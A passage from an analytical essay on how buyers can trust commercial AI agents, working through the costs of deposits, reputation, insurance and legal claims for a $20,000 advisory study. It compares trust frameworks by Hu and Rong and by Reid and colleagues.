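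Locking up $40,000 for six months would cost the adviser $7,200. Even a careful adviser would lose the $40,000 in 30% of cases, an average loss of $12,000. An honest adviser would have to charge $19,200 more to cover both, almost doubling the price. If the importer received the forfeited money, it would get the $12,000 back on average, but it would also have a reason to report a successful warehouse as a failure.

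Relying on the adviser's record is cheaper but much riskier. An agent that sells ten studies a month can sell 60, for $1.2 million, before the first client learns how its warehouse did. Reviews written before then mostly show whether the report was convincing. Tomašev and colleagues would lower a seller's reputation even for errors a client finds after the deadline for disputes, but this doesn't hurt an adviser who has already abandoned the name.

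Relying on the record would fail completely if a group of reviewers colluded. As a rule of thumb, *AgentCity* suggests a registration stake of 10% of a job's value for each identity, or $2,000 here. To create ten fake clients, the adviser would have to lock up $20,000, as much as the study costs. But the adviser would get this money back later, so keeping the fake clients would cost only $600 a month.

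### When the buyer needs a known firm

If the importer hires a registered company with assets and insurance, it can make a claim after the six months end. A court or arbitrator can also examine how the adviser did the work, which separates carelessness from bad luck much better than the warehouse's sales do.

Suppose the importer makes a claim whenever the warehouse disappoints, and the court finds against 80% of careless advisers and 5% of careful ones. A careless adviser then has a 40% chance of losing a case, and a careful one has a 1.5% chance. The penalty needs to be only about $20,800, which costs a careful adviser about $312 per study on average. The company doesn't have to lock up money, because the court can make it pay from its other assets.

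An expert panel could examine a pseudonymous adviser's notes in the same way. Someone would have to lock up the $20,800 deposit for six months, which would cost about $3,700. The deposit might be enough to deter carelessness, but it wouldn't cover the importer's loss on the lease. If the quality of the advice took three years to show, locking up the deposit would cost more than the deposit itself. A known firm with insurance may therefore be the only adequate answer for large losses that appear late.

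Checking the company and its insurance might cost $100, a contract $500, and the adviser's insurance $600 per study, for a total of $1,200, or 6% of the price. If a lawsuit costs $15,000 and has a 60% chance of success, it makes sense only for losses above $25,000, so the contract should name a cheaper arbitrator for disputes about the fee.

The largest remaining loss is $170,000 (the fee plus the lease), which the importer would bear without compensation if the adviser did careful work but was wrong.

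This arrangement fails if the company is disposable and leaves a court with nothing to seize. Insurance helps because the insurer can still pay after the company has gone. But the insurer also needs to know who both parties are. Otherwise, a cheat could insure an adviser for $600, pose as its unhappy client and claim far more.

### Where two published frameworks disagree

Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, sort the possible reasons for trusting an agent into six kinds.

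| Kind | What the trust rests on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | Credentials, usually signed by a third party | The adviser's insurance certificate |
| Claim | The agent's own description of itself | A data seller's list of shipping routes |
| Proof | Cryptographic or other verifiable evidence | The fingerprint of the programming tests |
| Stake | A deposit that the agent can lose | The programmer's $50 |
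| Reputation | Ratings and past dealings | The ranking of data sellers |
| Constraint | Technical limits on what an agent can do | The sandbox for the stock program |

Hu and Rong conclude that no single kind is enough, and the three cases support that conclusion. Escrow and instalments don't fit easily into any of the six kinds, because they reduce the need for trust instead of giving a reason for it.

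The advice is to "start trustless, then relax", with stricter requirements as the possible harm grows. An agent that only reads public information can rely on claims and credentials. Small, reversible payments also need signed instructions and small deposits. For high stakes, Hu and Rong want proofs or hardware attestation, plus a stake or insurance that matches the worst possible loss. Life-critical work also needs human oversight.

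The cases suggest that the ease of checking the work matters as much as the possible harm. A $20,000 program with good tests could use the same arrangement as the $500 one, with larger deposits. No proof can show that the $20,000 study is good advice, and a stake would be very expensive. Hu and Rong recognise that some work is harder to verify. At high stakes, they would also tie agents to legal entities, or to "qualified pseudonyms" that still let the victim seek compensation. For example, an insurer could know the adviser's identity and reveal it only if a client makes a claim.

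*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, by Reid and colleagues, starts by distinguishing three kinds of governance: one organisation runs all the agents, several organisations share a set of rules, or nobody is in charge. When nobody is in charge, Reid and colleagues advise treating every unfamiliar agent as untrustworthy, however cooperative it seems, and limiting what it can take. They don't prescribe particular safeguards, but they class binding agents to a principal as "foundational", meaning that other safeguards depend on it.

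The two frameworks therefore disagree about when a seller may remain unidentified. Hu and Rong accept pseudonyms when little is at stake. Reid and colleagues argue that reputation systems need persistent identities to work and an identity infrastructure to resist Sybil attacks. The data request and the programming job support Hu and Rong, since neither requires a known seller. Reid and colleagues might not object to either, because both limit what a stranger can take.

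Flow-based scores challenge Reid and colleagues more directly. Without identifying anyone's principal, the systems of Zhang and colleagues and of Ramji and colleagues limit what anyone can gain by using fake names, although both still rely on some parties being honest.

Hu and Rong would use reputation to rank agents but never to excuse them from other checks. The importer's agent uses it this way to choose data sellers. A year later, in *Dissociative Identity*, they and Van Kleek went further and rejected reputation for language-model agents. Reid and colleagues are more hopeful about reputation, provided someone builds the identity system first.

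For the $20,000 study, Reid and colleagues are right to put the principal first, because insurance and legal claims depend on knowing who is responsible. They also point out that legal remedies work at human speed. That makes them useless for a one-cent quote, but the delay matters much less to a client who has to wait six months to learn whether the advice was good.
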